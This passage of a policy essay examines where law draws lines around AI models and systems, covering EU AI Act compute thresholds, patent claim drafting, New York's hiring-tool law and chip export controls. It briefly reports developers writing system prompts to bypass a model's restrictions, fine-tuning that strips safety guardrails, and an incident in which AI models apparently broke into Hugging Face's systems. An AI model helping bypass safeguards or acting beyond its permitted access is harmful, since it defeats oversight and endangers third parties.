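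Treating the system prompt as separate from the model seems forced. The vendor could write "treat a long career gap as a lack of commitment" in the instructions, or it could fine-tune the network on decisions by a recruiter who thought so. Both versions might score applicants almost identically, but only fine-tuning changes the model. Engineers can even train a prompt by adjusting a short list of numbers that the network processes before each application. Those numbers would count as part of the model, even though a written instruction could have the same effect.

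The trained filter is also hard to classify. Sun and colleagues treat several trained parts as one model if they produce a single inference together and cannot do so separately. A network that spots references to religion can do its job alone, so it is probably best called a second model inside the same system. Elsewhere in the paper, though, they describe output filters in general as parts of the system. The classification matters because the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models lists filters among the ways a developer can reduce a model's risks.

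Companies do not draw the boundary between model and system consistently. OpenAI published a "model card" for GPT-3 but a "system card" for GPT-4, and Anthropic made the same change with Claude 3.7. Google DeepMind's model card for Gemini 3 Pro describes safety filters that belong to the product. Sun and colleagues say a company that sells a model bundled with such filters should still have a model provider's duties, whatever it calls the bundle. This seems right, since otherwise a developer could escape those duties by adding a filter.

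### When a change makes a firm the model's provider

The vendor's fine-tuning changed the model but did not necessarily create a new one. The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 treat the original developer and other companies differently. For the developer, a model begins with its pre-training run, the main training on a huge amount of data. Whatever changes the developer makes afterwards, before or after release, it remains the same model.

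A company that modifies another company's model becomes a provider only if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's rough test is whether the modification uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original model.

Suppose the vendor downloaded Developer A's model from the earlier example, which has 100 billion parameters and took 9.0 × 10²⁴ operations to train. The threshold is then:

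*9.0 × 10²⁴ ÷ 3 = 3.0 × 10²⁴ operations*

The vendor's fine-tuning on 5,000 applications took only a millionth of the threshold for becoming the provider of a general-purpose model. To reach the threshold, the vendor would need five billion applications, which would add five trillion tokens. Even below it, the vendor would have a system provider's duties once those apply.

If a modifier does not know how much compute was used to train the original model and cannot estimate it, the Commission applies a fixed threshold. This is a third of 10²⁵ operations for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for any other general-purpose model. The model in this example is just below the level at which systemic risk is presumed, so its fixed threshold is about 3.3 × 10²² operations, one-ninetieth of the threshold for a modifier who knows the original figure. A company that trained the model on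 another 100 billion tokens would use 6 × 10²² operations. It would count as a provider if it could not find out the original figure, but not if the developer had published it.

The Commission made the threshold relative because the same amount of new data takes more compute to process in a larger model. It expected few modifications to reach the threshold at first. Anyone whose modification reaches it need only document their own changes and the data they used for them. The guidelines do not bind the EU's Court of Justice, which has final authority to interpret the Act.

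Critics object that compute is a poor measure of how much a modification matters. Sun and colleagues cite evidence that a small amount of fine-tuning can disable a model's safety guardrails, while much heavier training may change its behaviour less. Hacker and Holweg, in *The regulation of fine-tuning*, would keep a compute threshold but combine it with "consequence scanning", a check on whether a modification creates a new risk or worsens an old one. One of their examples is a model that gives harmful advice in a sensitive conversation because its further training left out psychological warning signs. That training might use very little compute, but its possible consequences would be a good reason to examine it.

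Sun and colleagues reply that sorting modifications into substantial and insubstantial ones only shifts the argument to what "substantial" means. The same is true of the Commission's "significant change", which the one-third figure is meant to make practical. Hacker and Holweg also propose a more concrete test. If the original model is still available, testers can give it and the modified version the same inputs. If the original scored applicants with career gaps fairly but the vendor's version marked them down, the vendor's changes would probably be at fault. This takes more effort than counting operations, and it works only if testers think of the right inputs.

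The one-third rule looks weakest when someone removes the safeguards from a powerful downloadable model and publishes the result. This takes little compute, and the person may never build a system for a high-risk use. The European Commission could still rely on its broader test, which mentions a significant change in systemic risk. But its *General FAQ* says that modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances, "specifically when" they use more than a third of the original compute. A modifier who used far less could reasonably expect the Commission not to treat them as a provider.

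Companies can also make a model more dangerous without retraining it, for example by giving it memory and the ability to operate other software. Carey (2025), in *Regulating Uncertainty*, argues that the Act recognises systemic risk in models but does too little about it in systems, which may escape meaningful oversight unless they fall into a high-risk category. The gap is only partial, because the original developer still has duties when another firm builds its model into a system. But the developer may know nothing about the tools the other firm has added.

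### Three disputes over models and systems

Two developers launched the companion chatbot AlienChat in China in 2023, using another company's language model. According to HaystackID's *When AI Becomes Accomplice*, the service had 116,000 registered users when police arrested the pair in April 2024, and its 24,000 subscribers had paid more than 3.63 million yuan (about $520,000). In September 2025 a Shanghai court sentenced one developer to four years in prison and the other to eighteen months for producing obscene material for profit.

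The developers argued that the language model could already write explicit text and that their app merely gave people access to it. The court blamed what they had added, and Yicai Global's *China's First AI Pornography Case Is Adjourned at Second-Instance Trial* reports that they wrote system prompts to get around the model's restrictions. The appeal began in January 2026, but the court adjourned it to wait for expert opinions on the technology, according to The Star's *Jailed Chinese AI chatbot developers appeal in landmark pornography case* (2026).

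Sun and colleagues' definition supports the court's reasoning, because it places the prompts in the system. But the developers would have been just as responsible for the prompts if the law had counted the prompts as part of the model. It would be more useful to know how often the language model produced explicit text without them, and experts could test this if they had access to the same version. Even a high rate might not help the developers much if they knew that the product they were selling produced such text.

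In March 2023 Italy's data protection authority temporarily restricted ChatGPT, partly because it found that OpenAI had no proper legal basis for using personal data to train the underlying model. OpenAI restored the service in April after giving users more information and more control over their data. Sun and colleagues note that OpenAI did not say publicly whether it had removed or isolated the personal data used in earlier training.

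The order restricted a service, but part of the complaint was about training that had already shaped the weights. A clearer definition would have exposed this mismatch, though it probably would not have changed the result. OpenAI controlled both the model and the service, so the authority did not have to decide which company to pursue. A definition also would not have made it easier to remove one person's data from billions of weights.

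The distinction would matter more for the hiring tool, because different companies control its parts. If an applicant asked the vendor to erase her old application, the vendor could delete it from a database in minutes. But if the vendor had used the application for fine-tuning, it might have to discard the altered weights and repeat the training without her data. If the original developer had found the same text online and trained on it, the vendor could do almost nothing except stop using the model. Sun and colleagues would treat disputes about training data as disputes about the model, and disputes about data the tool looks up as disputes about the system. This helps identify the company that can act.

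Clearview AI, an American company, collected photographs from public websites and sold a facial recognition service. Its algorithm turns a face into a list of numbers, then compares that list with others in a database built from the photographs. By 2024 the database held more than 50 billion images. When regulators accused Clearview of violating people's privacy, the company argued that the algorithm was a neutral component separate from the database.

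Clearview's 2022 settlement with the American Civil Liberties Union treated the company's database and algorithm separately. Clearview admitted no liability but agreed to deny most private organisations access to the database, and to deny access to everyone in Illinois for five years. It could still sell the algorithm without the database. European, Canadian and Australian authorities instead treated the lists of numbers representing faces as biometric data about identifiable people, and Clearview had to stop operating there.

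Under Sun and colleagues' definition, Clearview was right that the recognition network, which is a model, is separate from the stored lists, which are data that the system consults. But this does not make the network neutral, because Sun and colleagues also treat the data that produced a model's weights as part of the model's legal scope. The countries disagreed mainly because their privacy laws differ, and they could have reached different results even with the same definition of a model. A shared definition would mainly have made it easier to see which part each decision restricted.

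### Models that never leave the company

The Act's rules for general-purpose models apply to companies that place a model on the EU market, but a developer can use a powerful model internally without releasing it. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) connects this to the July 2026 break-in by OpenAI's models at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI later reported that an "internal-only research model" had the broadest confirmed role. Andrš argues that companies cannot assume unreleased models are outside the Act.

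The wording of the Act gives developers a good argument that models used only inside the company fall outside it. Making a model available on the market means supplying it for distribution or use in the course of a commercial activity, and a company that lets its own engineers use a model has not obviously supplied it to anyone. The definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. Using a model to design experiments for its successor seems to fit that exception closely, although this is also the kind of internal use that worries people most.

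The Commission's guidelines are broader, and count a model as placed on the market if its developer uses it for internal processes that are essential to a product or service for others, or that affect the rights of people in the EU. A developer that used an unreleased model to screen job applicants in Paris would probably meet this test, because rejecting applicants can affect their rights, but one that only let its staff use the model to prove theorems probably would not.

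A model that writes much of the code for the company's next product is harder to classify. The company could not have made the product in the same way without it, so it may be essential. But the company could reply that the finished product runs without the internal model, and that using an ordinary development tool to make something for sale does not put the tool itself on the market. The guidelines do not define "essential", and the Court of Justice could reject the Commission's reading altogether.

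Regulators could also argue that an internal research version might count as part of a model the company already sells, because the Commission treats everything a developer makes from one pre-training run as the same model. If that model had systemic risk, the developer would have to keep assessing its risks and report serious incidents. But the argument would fail if the research version came from a separate pre-training run, even if the two versions were equally good at breaking into other companies' computers.

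A definition could therefore decide whether the Act covers an internal model, whereas it would have mattered less for AlienChat, ChatGPT in Italy or Clearview. Sun and colleagues do not provide a definition that could decide this, because they leave open when altered weights become a new model. New York's RAISE Act will largely avoid the problem, because it requires large frontier developers to report on risks from internal use whether or not a model is on the market.

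## Escaping a category by describing the product differently

Officials usually classify a product from written descriptions, often supplied by the company that makes or uses it. When a legal category depends on wording, a company can sometimes escape it by changing the description without changing the product. American patent attorneys have done this with software since the 1970s, so patents offer the longest record of how well such categories work.

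### One invention in several forms

In *Benson*, the Supreme Court had rejected claims to a process. The US patent statute lists machines and manufactured articles separately from processes, so attorneys began to present programs as machines or articles. Thomas Johnston, for example, applied to patent a program that let a bank's customers sort their payments by type of expense, which he called a "record-keeping machine system". The patent appeals court accepted this in 1974, reasoning that *Benson* was about processes. Judge Giles Rich dissented, arguing that a competent attorney could describe such an invention as either a process or a machine. Two years later the Supreme Court rejected Johnston's application because the invention was obvious, without deciding whether the label mattered.

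Other attorneys claimed circuits. The claim in *Alappat*, the oscilloscope case, listed arithmetic circuits and a memory, though it also covered an ordinary computer with the right program. In 1995 IBM argued that a floppy disk holding a program was a manufactured article, and the patent office dropped its objection before the appeals court could rule. Claims like IBM's also had an honest use against companies that sold disks. Selling a disk does not carry out the steps of a method, so a patent owner with only a method claim might have to pursue the company's customers.

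Alice's patents on settling trades contain method, system and storage-medium claims. Two of them describe nearly the same invention:

| | As a method | As a machine |
|---|---|---|
| opening words | "A method of exchanging obligations as between parties" | "A data processing system to enable the exchange of an obligation between parties" |
| shadow accounts | a supervisory institution creates them | a data storage unit holds them |
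| each trade | the institution adjusts the accounts, and allows only trades they can cover | a computer does the same |
| end of the day | the institution tells the real banks what to pay | the computer generates the instruction |

In 2013, before the case reached the Supreme Court, ten judges of the Federal Circuit considered these claims. Eight of them thought the method, storage-medium and system claims should stand or fall together. Yet seven judges voted against the method and storage-medium claims, while the court split five to five on the system claims. The Supreme Court then rejected all three kinds of claim and repeated a warning from *Flook* that eligibility must not "depend simply on the draftsman's art".

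That warning was 36 years old by then, and lower courts had sometimes acted on it. In 1980, for example, the patent appeals court treated a claim to "means" for processing seismic signals as a method claim, because the words covered any equipment that could do the calculations. But judges also had good reasons to accept machine claims. Engineers could build many of these inventions as circuits, which were plainly machines, and it seemed arbitrary to refuse a patent because a program produced the same result. *Diehr* also required judges to read a claim as a whole, including its hardware. A judge who wanted to look beyond the hardware needed a way to identify what the invention really was, and the abstract-idea cases had not supplied one.

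The Supreme Court decided no case on software eligibility between 1981 and 2010, so nobody corrected the lower courts during that time. Rich, who had objected to Johnston's machine claim, wrote the opinions that upheld the claims in *Alappat* and *State Street*. The application in *State Street* originally contained six method claims and six machine claims. According to the patent's owner, the examiner considered rejecting it as ineligible but allowed the machine claims once the applicant dropped the method claims.

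### Wording an application for another examiner

*State Street* led to a rush of business-method applications, and in March 2000 the patent office announced that it would review them more strictly. A second examiner would check any application the office was about to allow in class 705, its category for data processing in finance, business practice, management and pricing.

Applicants cannot choose their class, but they can influence it, because the office assigns it mainly by reading the claims. The hiring vendor's "method of ranking job applicants" would have gone to class 705, which had a subdivision for hiring. If the vendor had instead claimed the same tool as a method of adjusting a neural network's weights to rank documents, the application might have gone to class 706, for artificial intelligence, and avoided the second review. John Allison and Starling Hunter argued in 2006 that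 singling out one technology for stricter examination was a mistake because applicants could avoid it by wording their claims differently.

The office stopped using these classes in 2015, but it still sends business methods to particular groups of examiners. Attorneys can now buy software that predicts which group will receive a draft. The group matters even on appeal. Kesan and Wang (2020), in *Eligible Subject Matter at the Patent Office*, cite a count of 500 appeals in which the office's appeal board fully upheld 80% of the eligibility rejections from business-method examiners. For three groups that examine software and communications, the figures were 55%, 61% and 66%. Some of that gap is presumably because business methods are more often ineligible, so it does not measure how much an applicant would gain by getting the same invention sent to a different group.

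### Rejections before and after *Alice*

If wording matters a lot, applicants who knew about *Alice* when they wrote their applications should have done better than those who had already filed. Kesan and Wang tested this with 4.48 million office actions, the patent office's formal decisions on applications, from 2012 to 2016. They compared applications filed before *Alice* but examined after it with applications filed after it. The table gives the share of final decisions, allowances or rejections, that included a rejection for ineligibility.

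| Examining group | Decided before *Alice* | Filed before, decided after | Filed after |
|---|---|---|---|
| bioinformatics (two units) | 17.9% | 72.4% | 72.8% |
| "business methods" | 8.5% | 45.4% | 14.1% |
| cryptography and security | about 8–10% | 19.3% | 22.5% |
| software in general | 6.5% | 9.7% | 9.8% |

To separate the effect of *Alice* from other changes, they compared each group with examiners of manufacturing devices, who almost never reject anything as ineligible. Leaving out some controls, their model is:

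*ln(odds of rejection) = a + bG + cT + d(G × T)*

Here *G* is 1 for the group under study and 0 for manufacturing, and *T* is 1 after *Alice* and 0 before. The coefficient *d* measures the extra change in the group under study. For business-method applications already on file, counting initial and final decisions together, *d* was 1.518. The odds of rejection therefore rose about 4.6 (*e*^1.518) times as much as in manufacturing. (A coefficient of this kind measures a change in odds, though Kesan and Wang call this an 82% increase in probability.) For applications filed after *Alice*, *d* was −0.383, so the odds rose only about 0.7 times as much as in manufacturing.

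The pattern differs in the finance and e-commerce units, which weakens what looks like strong evidence that applicants had learned to write around the decision. In finance, *Alice* raised the odds of rejection about fiftyfold for applications already on file and still nearly thirtyfold for later ones. In e-commerce, it raised them about twentyfold for both. The applications most like Alice's own therefore gained little or nothing from later drafting.

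The breadth of the category probably explains some of the contrast. Kesan and Wang use "business methods" to mean a whole department of the patent office, which also examines inventions in transport, construction and agriculture. Finance and e-commerce supplied less than a quarter of its office actions. If later applications from those two units took longer to reach a decision, the department's average would have improved even if no applicant had changed the wording of an application. The data also end in December 2016, so any application filed after *Alice* that had received a final decision by then had moved unusually fast.

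If some of the improvement was real, applicants may have disguised the same inventions, learned to explain the technical side of them properly, or stopped filing the weakest ones. If they disguised them, some relabelled business methods should have appeared in neighbouring groups. Consistent with this, among applications examined after *Alice*, the share of office actions with an eligibility rejection was higher for later filings than for earlier ones in computer networks (26.5% against 18%) and in cryptography (24.4% against 18%). But examiners in those groups may have grown stricter. Kesan and Wang's figures cannot separate these explanations, because they count decisions and do not compare the inventions. Kesan and Wang's method also assumes that the groups would have followed parallel trends without *Alice*, which they concede they cannot prove.

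The patent office's own study, *Adjusting to Alice* (Toole and Pairolero, 2020), avoided the problem by excluding redrafted applications. It used only applications filed before the decision and looked only at the examiner's first response, before attorneys could do much to influence it. It compared 33 technology classes, chosen because courts had heard abstract-idea disputes about patents in them, with 382 classes that had no such cases, and it allowed for differences between individual examiners. The 31% rise in the chance of a first rejection for ineligibility therefore reflects a change in how examiners treated applications written under the old rules, and is not evidence of evasion or learning by applicants. It explains why attorneys would want to redraft, since the same words had become much more likely to fail.

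### Hiring tools that "substantially assist"

New York City's Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, applies to a tool depending on how an employer uses it. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) says the law covers software based on machine learning, statistics or similar methods if it is used to "substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making". An employer with such a tool must commission an independent bias audit of it every year, publish a summary of the results and notify candidates.

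The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had to define "substantially assist". It published two drafts and took comments on both, according to DCWP's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023). Under the final rule, a tool counts if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's. Suppose two employers buy the same hiring tool and combine its score with two other marks:

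| | Employer A | Employer B |
|---|---|---|
| tool's score | 40% | 33% |
| recruiter's mark for the CV | 30% | 34% |
| written test | 30% | 33% |
| covered by the law? | yes | probably not |

If the tool takes 20 points off an applicant's score for a career gap, she loses 8 points overall at A and 6.6 at B. Only A has to check whether the tool does the same to other women. B may have chosen its weights for good reasons, or its lawyer may have chosen them to avoid the check. The tool may also have more influence at B than its weight suggests, since a recruiter who sees a low score first might mark the CV down as well.

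For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students searched the websites and job pages of 391 employers for bias audits and notices to candidates. They did this in October and November 2023, spending up to half an hour on each employer. The search and a follow-up survey found 18 audits and 13 notices. Of the 267 employers that were advertising jobs in New York City at the time, 14 had posted audits and 12 had posted notices.

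These figures do not give a rate of compliance, because nobody outside the companies knows how many of the 391 employers used covered tools. If only 20 did, 18 audits would mean that 90% had complied, but if 300 did, the rate would be 6%. An employer for which the students found no notice may not use such a tool, may never have heard of the law, or may have decided that its tool is not covered. It may still be looking for an auditor, or have an audit that it prefers not to publish. It may also have put its notices somewhere hard to find, or send them by email, which the students could not see because they did not submit applications. *Null Compliance* takes its title from this situation, in which nobody can tell from missing documents whether an employer broke the law. The sample also consisted mostly of employers that recruit university graduates, so it may not represent the city's employers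 as a whole.

Of the 26 employers that answered the survey, 23 said that the law did not apply to them. Some of those may have used no tool at all. But one employer in the study published a bias audit with a long disclaimer that its tool was not covered, and others posted statements that they did not rely *solely* on such tools, which is not enough to escape the law. Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) also wrongly described the law as applying to employers that "depend solely on AI".

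One company told the researchers that it had stopped using these tools for jobs in New York. This avoids the law without gaming it, because applicants for those jobs no longer face the software the law was meant to check.

Employers had a reason to stay outside the law even if an audit cost them little. The law sets no limit on how unequal the results may be, but a rejected applicant could use a bad audit as evidence in a discrimination case. Only nine of the 386 ratios in the published audits were below the four-fifths warning level. But auditors interviewed for a related study said that many tools on the market fall below it and that some clients had paid for audits and then declined to publish them. This suggests that employers tended to publish the favourable audits, though it does not show how many held back results.

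More audits appeared later, and Gerchick and colleagues (2025) collected 116 that were public by early November 2024. But the city did little to check the audits or the employers that had none. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller called its enforcement ineffective. According to DLA Piper, the department had reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible problems in the same set. Three-quarters of the staff's test calls to the city's hotline never reached the department. Cunningham and Witt (2026) add in *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* that the department did not consistently use the help available from the city's technology office when deciding whether a tool was covered.

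These failures make it harder to blame the definition alone. The department could have tested some employers' claims to be outside the law by interviewing recruiters and watching them use the software, and it has now agreed to do this where appropriate. It would still have to show that a recruiter actually gave the score more weight than any other factor, which is difficult when the employer's written policy gives it 33%.

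Other states have worded their laws differently. Connecticut's law, which takes effect in October 2027, will apply when a tool's output is a "substantial factor" in an employment decision, so Employer B would probably be covered. Employers will still be the first to judge what is substantial. Since January 2026, Illinois has banned the use of AI that has a discriminatory effect in employment decisions. An employer there gains much less by describing its tool as a minor aid, though it can still dispute that the tool is AI or that it had a discriminatory effect.

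### An exemption that providers apply to themselves

The EU's AI Act lets the company that makes a system decide, at first, whether a listed use such as recruitment is really high-risk. Under Article 6, a system on the list is exempt if it poses no significant risk of harm to people's health, safety or rights, including because it does not materially influence decisions. It must also meet at least one of these conditions:

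1. It performs a narrow procedural task.
2. It improves the result of work that a person has already completed.
3. It detects patterns in earlier decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the human assessment unless a person properly reviews it.
4. It only prepares for an assessment.

Vendors could describe many products in ways that fit the last condition. A vendor might say that its tool "prepares files for the recruiter's assessment", which is true of a tool that puts CVs in a common format and, in a sense, of one that ranks them. But under the Act, a system that profiles people is always high-risk, and profiling includes using personal data to evaluate somebody's likely performance at work. To avoid that classification, the vendor would have to deny that its scores evaluate applicants, and an inspector could disprove that by running the tool. This is easier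 than proving how much a New York recruiter relied on a score.

A provider that claims the exemption must write down its reasons before selling the system and show them to the authorities on request. It must also register itself and the system in a public EU database. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed dropping the registration requirement in the 2026 amendment, which would have left the reasons in the provider's own files, but Parliament and the Council kept the requirement. Digital Policy Alert's *European Parliament and Council of the EU reached provisional agreement* (2026) lists registration among the duties in the deal of 7 May, and the Council adopted the amendment on 29 June.

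Registration would partly solve the problem the students met in New York. Officials, journalists and rival vendors could see which companies had claimed the exemption and ask why one ranking tool was exempt when a similar one was not. An authority can reclassify a system and fine a provider that misclassified it to avoid the duties.

However, the database will not include every company that escapes the category, because a provider claims this exemption only after accepting that its product is an AI system with a listed use. A vendor that calls its product a document search engine, or says that its regression formula is not AI, has nothing to register. Keeping the registration duty may therefore make these broader denials more attractive to a company that wants to avoid attention. There is no evidence yet, because the high-risk rules for listed uses do not apply until December 2027.

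### Who writes the description and who can test it

In all three cases, the party with the most to gain from a classification writes the description that determines it. The cases differ in how easily anyone else can test that description.

| Legal line | Who describes the product | Who can challenge the description | What outsiders can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| patent eligibility | the applicant's attorney | an examiner, and later a rival in court | the claims, and usually the correspondence with the examiner |
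| Local Law 144 | the employer | the city, usually after a complaint | often nothing |
| the AI Act's exemption | the provider | a national authority | an entry in a database |

Patent applications receive by far the closest reading, because an examiner reads each one and a rival facing a lawsuit will pay lawyers to attack every word. Machine claims still worked for much of the period between *Benson* and *Alice*, so scrutiny alone does not stop this kind of gaming. Examiners could see that a claim described a program as a machine, but they had no settled rule about whether that mattered. New York has the opposite problem, since its rule on weighting is fairly clear but the city seldom sees the facts.

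Patent applicants also lose almost nothing by adding these words. Extra detail normally narrows a patent, but mentioning a computer and a data storage unit barely narrows it when every competitor uses both. An employer that plays down its hiring tool loses just as little if only a city official reads the description.

The employer's supplier has to persuade customers, however, and few will pay much for a tool that hardly affects their decisions. The European Commission's draft guidelines make use of this by treating sales materials as evidence of a system's purpose. Patents could also be used as evidence. If the supplier told the patent office that its system scores job applicants and lists them by score, it would struggle to convince a regulator that the tool only prepares files.

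## Escaping a number by redesigning the product

A numerical limit leaves less room for argument than a phrase like "substantially assist", because someone with the right records or equipment can check it. But a company can still change its product until it falls under the limit. The best evidence that companies do this comes from American restrictions on selling AI chips to China.

### Chips with slower connections

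The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that controls exports, introduced these limits in October 2022. According to its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), the aim was to restrict China's access to advanced computing for nuclear weapons development, intelligence gathering and surveillance. BIS can't tell from a chip's design how a buyer will use it, so it set limits on two technical measures.

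One was processing performance. BIS now calls its measure total processing performance (TPP). To calculate it, an exporter multiplies the number of operations a chip can do per second, in trillions, by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100 can do about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers:

*TPP = 989 × 16 ≈ 15,800*

The limit was 4,800. The other measure was interconnect speed, the rate at which a chip exchanges data with other chips. The law firm ArentFox's *Summary of ECCN Changes* (2022) puts the limit for interconnect speed at 600 gigabytes per second (GB/s). The control covered only chips that reached both limits, and BIS would normally refuse a licence to export those chips to China.

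Interconnect speed matters because developers divide the training of a large model among thousands of chips, which have to exchange results at every step. Suppose each step takes 80 milliseconds of calculation and then 20 milliseconds of exchange at 600 GB/s. Cutting the interconnect speed by a third, to 400 GB/s, lengthens the exchange to 30 milliseconds and the whole step from 100 to 110 milliseconds, so training takes only 10% longer.

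Nvidia's A100 reached both limits. The company made a version for Chinese customers, the A800, which calculated as fast as the A100 but exchanged data at only 400 GB/s. It later modified the H100 in much the same way to make the H800. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the Chinese versions as legal and says that Nvidia designed them to stay under the interconnect limit.

Evidence of redesign is seldom this clear. Nvidia made the chips for China, the country the rule targeted, and they differed from its ordinary chips mainly in a measure the rule used. They kept most of the capability BIS wanted to restrict. According to BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), which updated the earlier rule, some chips below the limits could provide "nearly comparable AI model training capability".

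### The limits of October 2023

The 2023 rule dropped the interconnect limit, so the A800 and H800 needed licences because of their processing performance alone. BIS also wanted to stop buyers from combining many smaller chips that were each below the 4,800 limit. It could have lowered the limit to 1,600 for all chips, but CSET explains that this would also have covered discontinued data-centre chips and ordinary gaming chips.

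BIS therefore added a limit on performance density, which is a chip's TPP divided by the area of its processing silicon in square millimetres. Newer chips have a higher density because they do more work in the same area. The A100 has an area of 826 square millimetres and a density of about 6.0. If Nvidia had divided it into three equal chips, each would have had a TPP of 1,664 but the same density. That is above the new limit of 5.92, so all three would still have needed a licence. In a summary of the rule, BIS described the density limit as a way to preempt future workarounds.

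Exporters could send chips slightly below these limits to China after notifying BIS and waiting 25 days, unless BIS objected. Gaming chips got lighter treatment if they were not designed or marketed for data centres, so even this technical rule depended partly on how a company described its product.

Nvidia responded to the new limits with another chip for China, the H20. The table gives approximate figures for the fastest data-centre version of each chip.

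| Limit or chip | Processing performance (TPP) | Interconnect (GB/s) | Performance density | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *2022 limit (both figures)* | 4,800 | 600 | none | none |
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | 6.0 | 2,000 |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | 6.0 | 2,000 |
| H100 | 15,800 | 900 | 19.4 | 3,350 |
| H800 | 15,800 | 400 | 19.4 | 3,350 |
| *2023 limit, full licence* | 4,800 | none | any | none |
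| *or* | 1,600 | none | 5.92 | none |
| *2023 limit, notification* | 2,400 | none | 1.6 | none |
| *or* | 1,600 | none | 3.2 | none |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | 2.9 | 4,000 |
| *2026 ceiling for case-by-case review* | 21,000 | none | none | 6,500 |
| H200 | 15,800 | 900 | 19.4 | 4,800 |

The H20's TPP is about 1% below the level at which Nvidia would have had to notify BIS, and its density is also just low enough. Since BIS had dropped the interconnect limit, Nvidia gave the H20 the same interconnect speed as the H100.

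The H20 has 15% of the H100's processing performance, so it is poorly suited to training a large model. But it has more memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip reads from its own memory. Bandwidth matters when a finished model answers questions, because the chip has to read the model's weights repeatedly to produce each answer. The 2023 limits were aimed at training, so they allowed a chip that runs models well. In April 2025 the government told Nvidia it would need a licence for the H20 as well. The Fab's *The October 2023 Reload*, an unsigned online history of the chip industry, calls this pattern a ratchet, in which officials respond to each workaround within about a year.

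BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), published in January, then loosened the controls by ending the presumption that BIS would refuse licences for many of these chips. BIS now considers applications to export them to China case by case if their TPP is below 21,000 and their memory bandwidth is below 6,500 GB/s. Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X fall below both limits. An exporter may send China no more than half as many units of a chip as it ships for use in the United States. The 2023 limits still help determine which chips need a licence, but exporters can now get one for the H200, which has nearly seven times the H20's processing performance.

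### Renting chips abroad

The 2022 limits applied to shipments. If an American company ships chips to a data centre in Malaysia and they stay there, the chips have not gone to China, even if a Chinese company rents them. The Chinese company sends its data over the internet and receives a finished model. BIS had advised in 2009 that providing computing power to a customer was a service and not itself an export.

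A commenter on the 2022 rule warned BIS that Chinese customers could get around it this way. BIS replied in 2023 that it shared the concern and was still considering what to do. In the meantime, it dealt with the related problem of Chinese companies buying chips through foreign subsidiaries. Since November 2023, exporters have needed a licence to supply a company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, wherever the chips are going. BIS reminded exporters of this in May in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026). But as CSET pointed out, the same companies could still rent chips from cloud providers based outside China, including American ones.

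Renting replaced a sale covered by the rule with a service outside it, so no one had to redesign a chip or describe it differently. The customer still got the ability to train large models, which BIS had wanted to restrict.

On 19 November 2026 a new rule took effect, which BIS (2026) presented as a way to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to circumvent the chip restrictions. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence to export advanced chips when the exporter knows that they are going to a data centre that will provide a significant volume of computing power to certain companies. These are companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in China, Macau or another place under an American arms embargo. (The rule refers to AI as "Super Intelligence", because an executive order has changed the government's term for it.)

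Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that "significant" means more than 12 million TPP in total. About 760 H100s would reach that figure:

*12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760*

At half their top speed, 760 H100s would take about ten months to complete a training run of 10²⁵ operations, and more than eight years for one of 10²⁶. The limit therefore leaves Chinese customers enough computing power for many smaller projects but makes it impractical to train the largest models without a licence.

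The rule also covers chips that are already abroad. If a data centre starts renting more than the limit to these customers, it needs a licence even if it had other plans when it bought the chips. Data centres that were already doing this have 90 days to get one. Separately, the rule requires licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a higher risk that someone will divert them. American companies that meet reporting requirements don't need these licences.

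The limit applies to "linked" data centres together, because a customer could otherwise spread its work over several buildings. Morrison Foerster advise operators to check whether their sites count as linked and consider separating the computing they provide to Chinese customers from the rest. This is ordinary legal advice, but it means operators already have a reason to arrange their sites and contracts around the new number.

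The rule also has an exemption based on use, for commercial recommender systems such as those that suggest products to online shoppers. Chips that run a recommender system in the morning can train a language model in the afternoon, so a data centre operator that relies on the exemption has to know what its customers are using the chips for. By early December the rule had been in force for only about two weeks, too short a time to show whether operators can do this.

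### Whether the same has happened with training compute

A chip limit is based on how fast hardware can compute, while a training-compute threshold is based on how much computation went into training a model. Developers could in principle redesign models to fall below a threshold, as Nvidia did with chips.

The evidence that developers have redesigned models to avoid legal thresholds is much weaker. Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, warn that loose counting rules would give developers a strong incentive to exploit them. Harned, in *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute*, an article for the law firm Fenwick, predicts similar problems. Neither names a developer that has changed a model for this reason, but such changes could have gone unnoticed because most of the figures that would reveal them are private.

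Meta announced in July 2024 that its largest Llama 3.1 model had taken 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations to train, nearly four times the EU's higher threshold of 10²⁵. The company evidently had not tried to keep the model below that threshold, though the EU's duties for such models were still a year away.

DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024, was below the threshold. The model has 671 billion parameters but uses only about 37 billion of them for each token, and it trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. The usual formula, with only the parameters in use, gives:

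*6 × (37 × 10⁹) × (14.8 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations*

If the model had used all its parameters for every token, the same training would have taken about eighteen times as many operations and far exceeded 10²⁵. But DeepSeek trained the model on 2,048 H800s, and using fewer operations saved time and money, which were good reasons to economise regardless of European law. This looks like an ordinary efficiency gain, but a regulator who saw only the final count could not distinguish it from a deliberate attempt to stay below the threshold.

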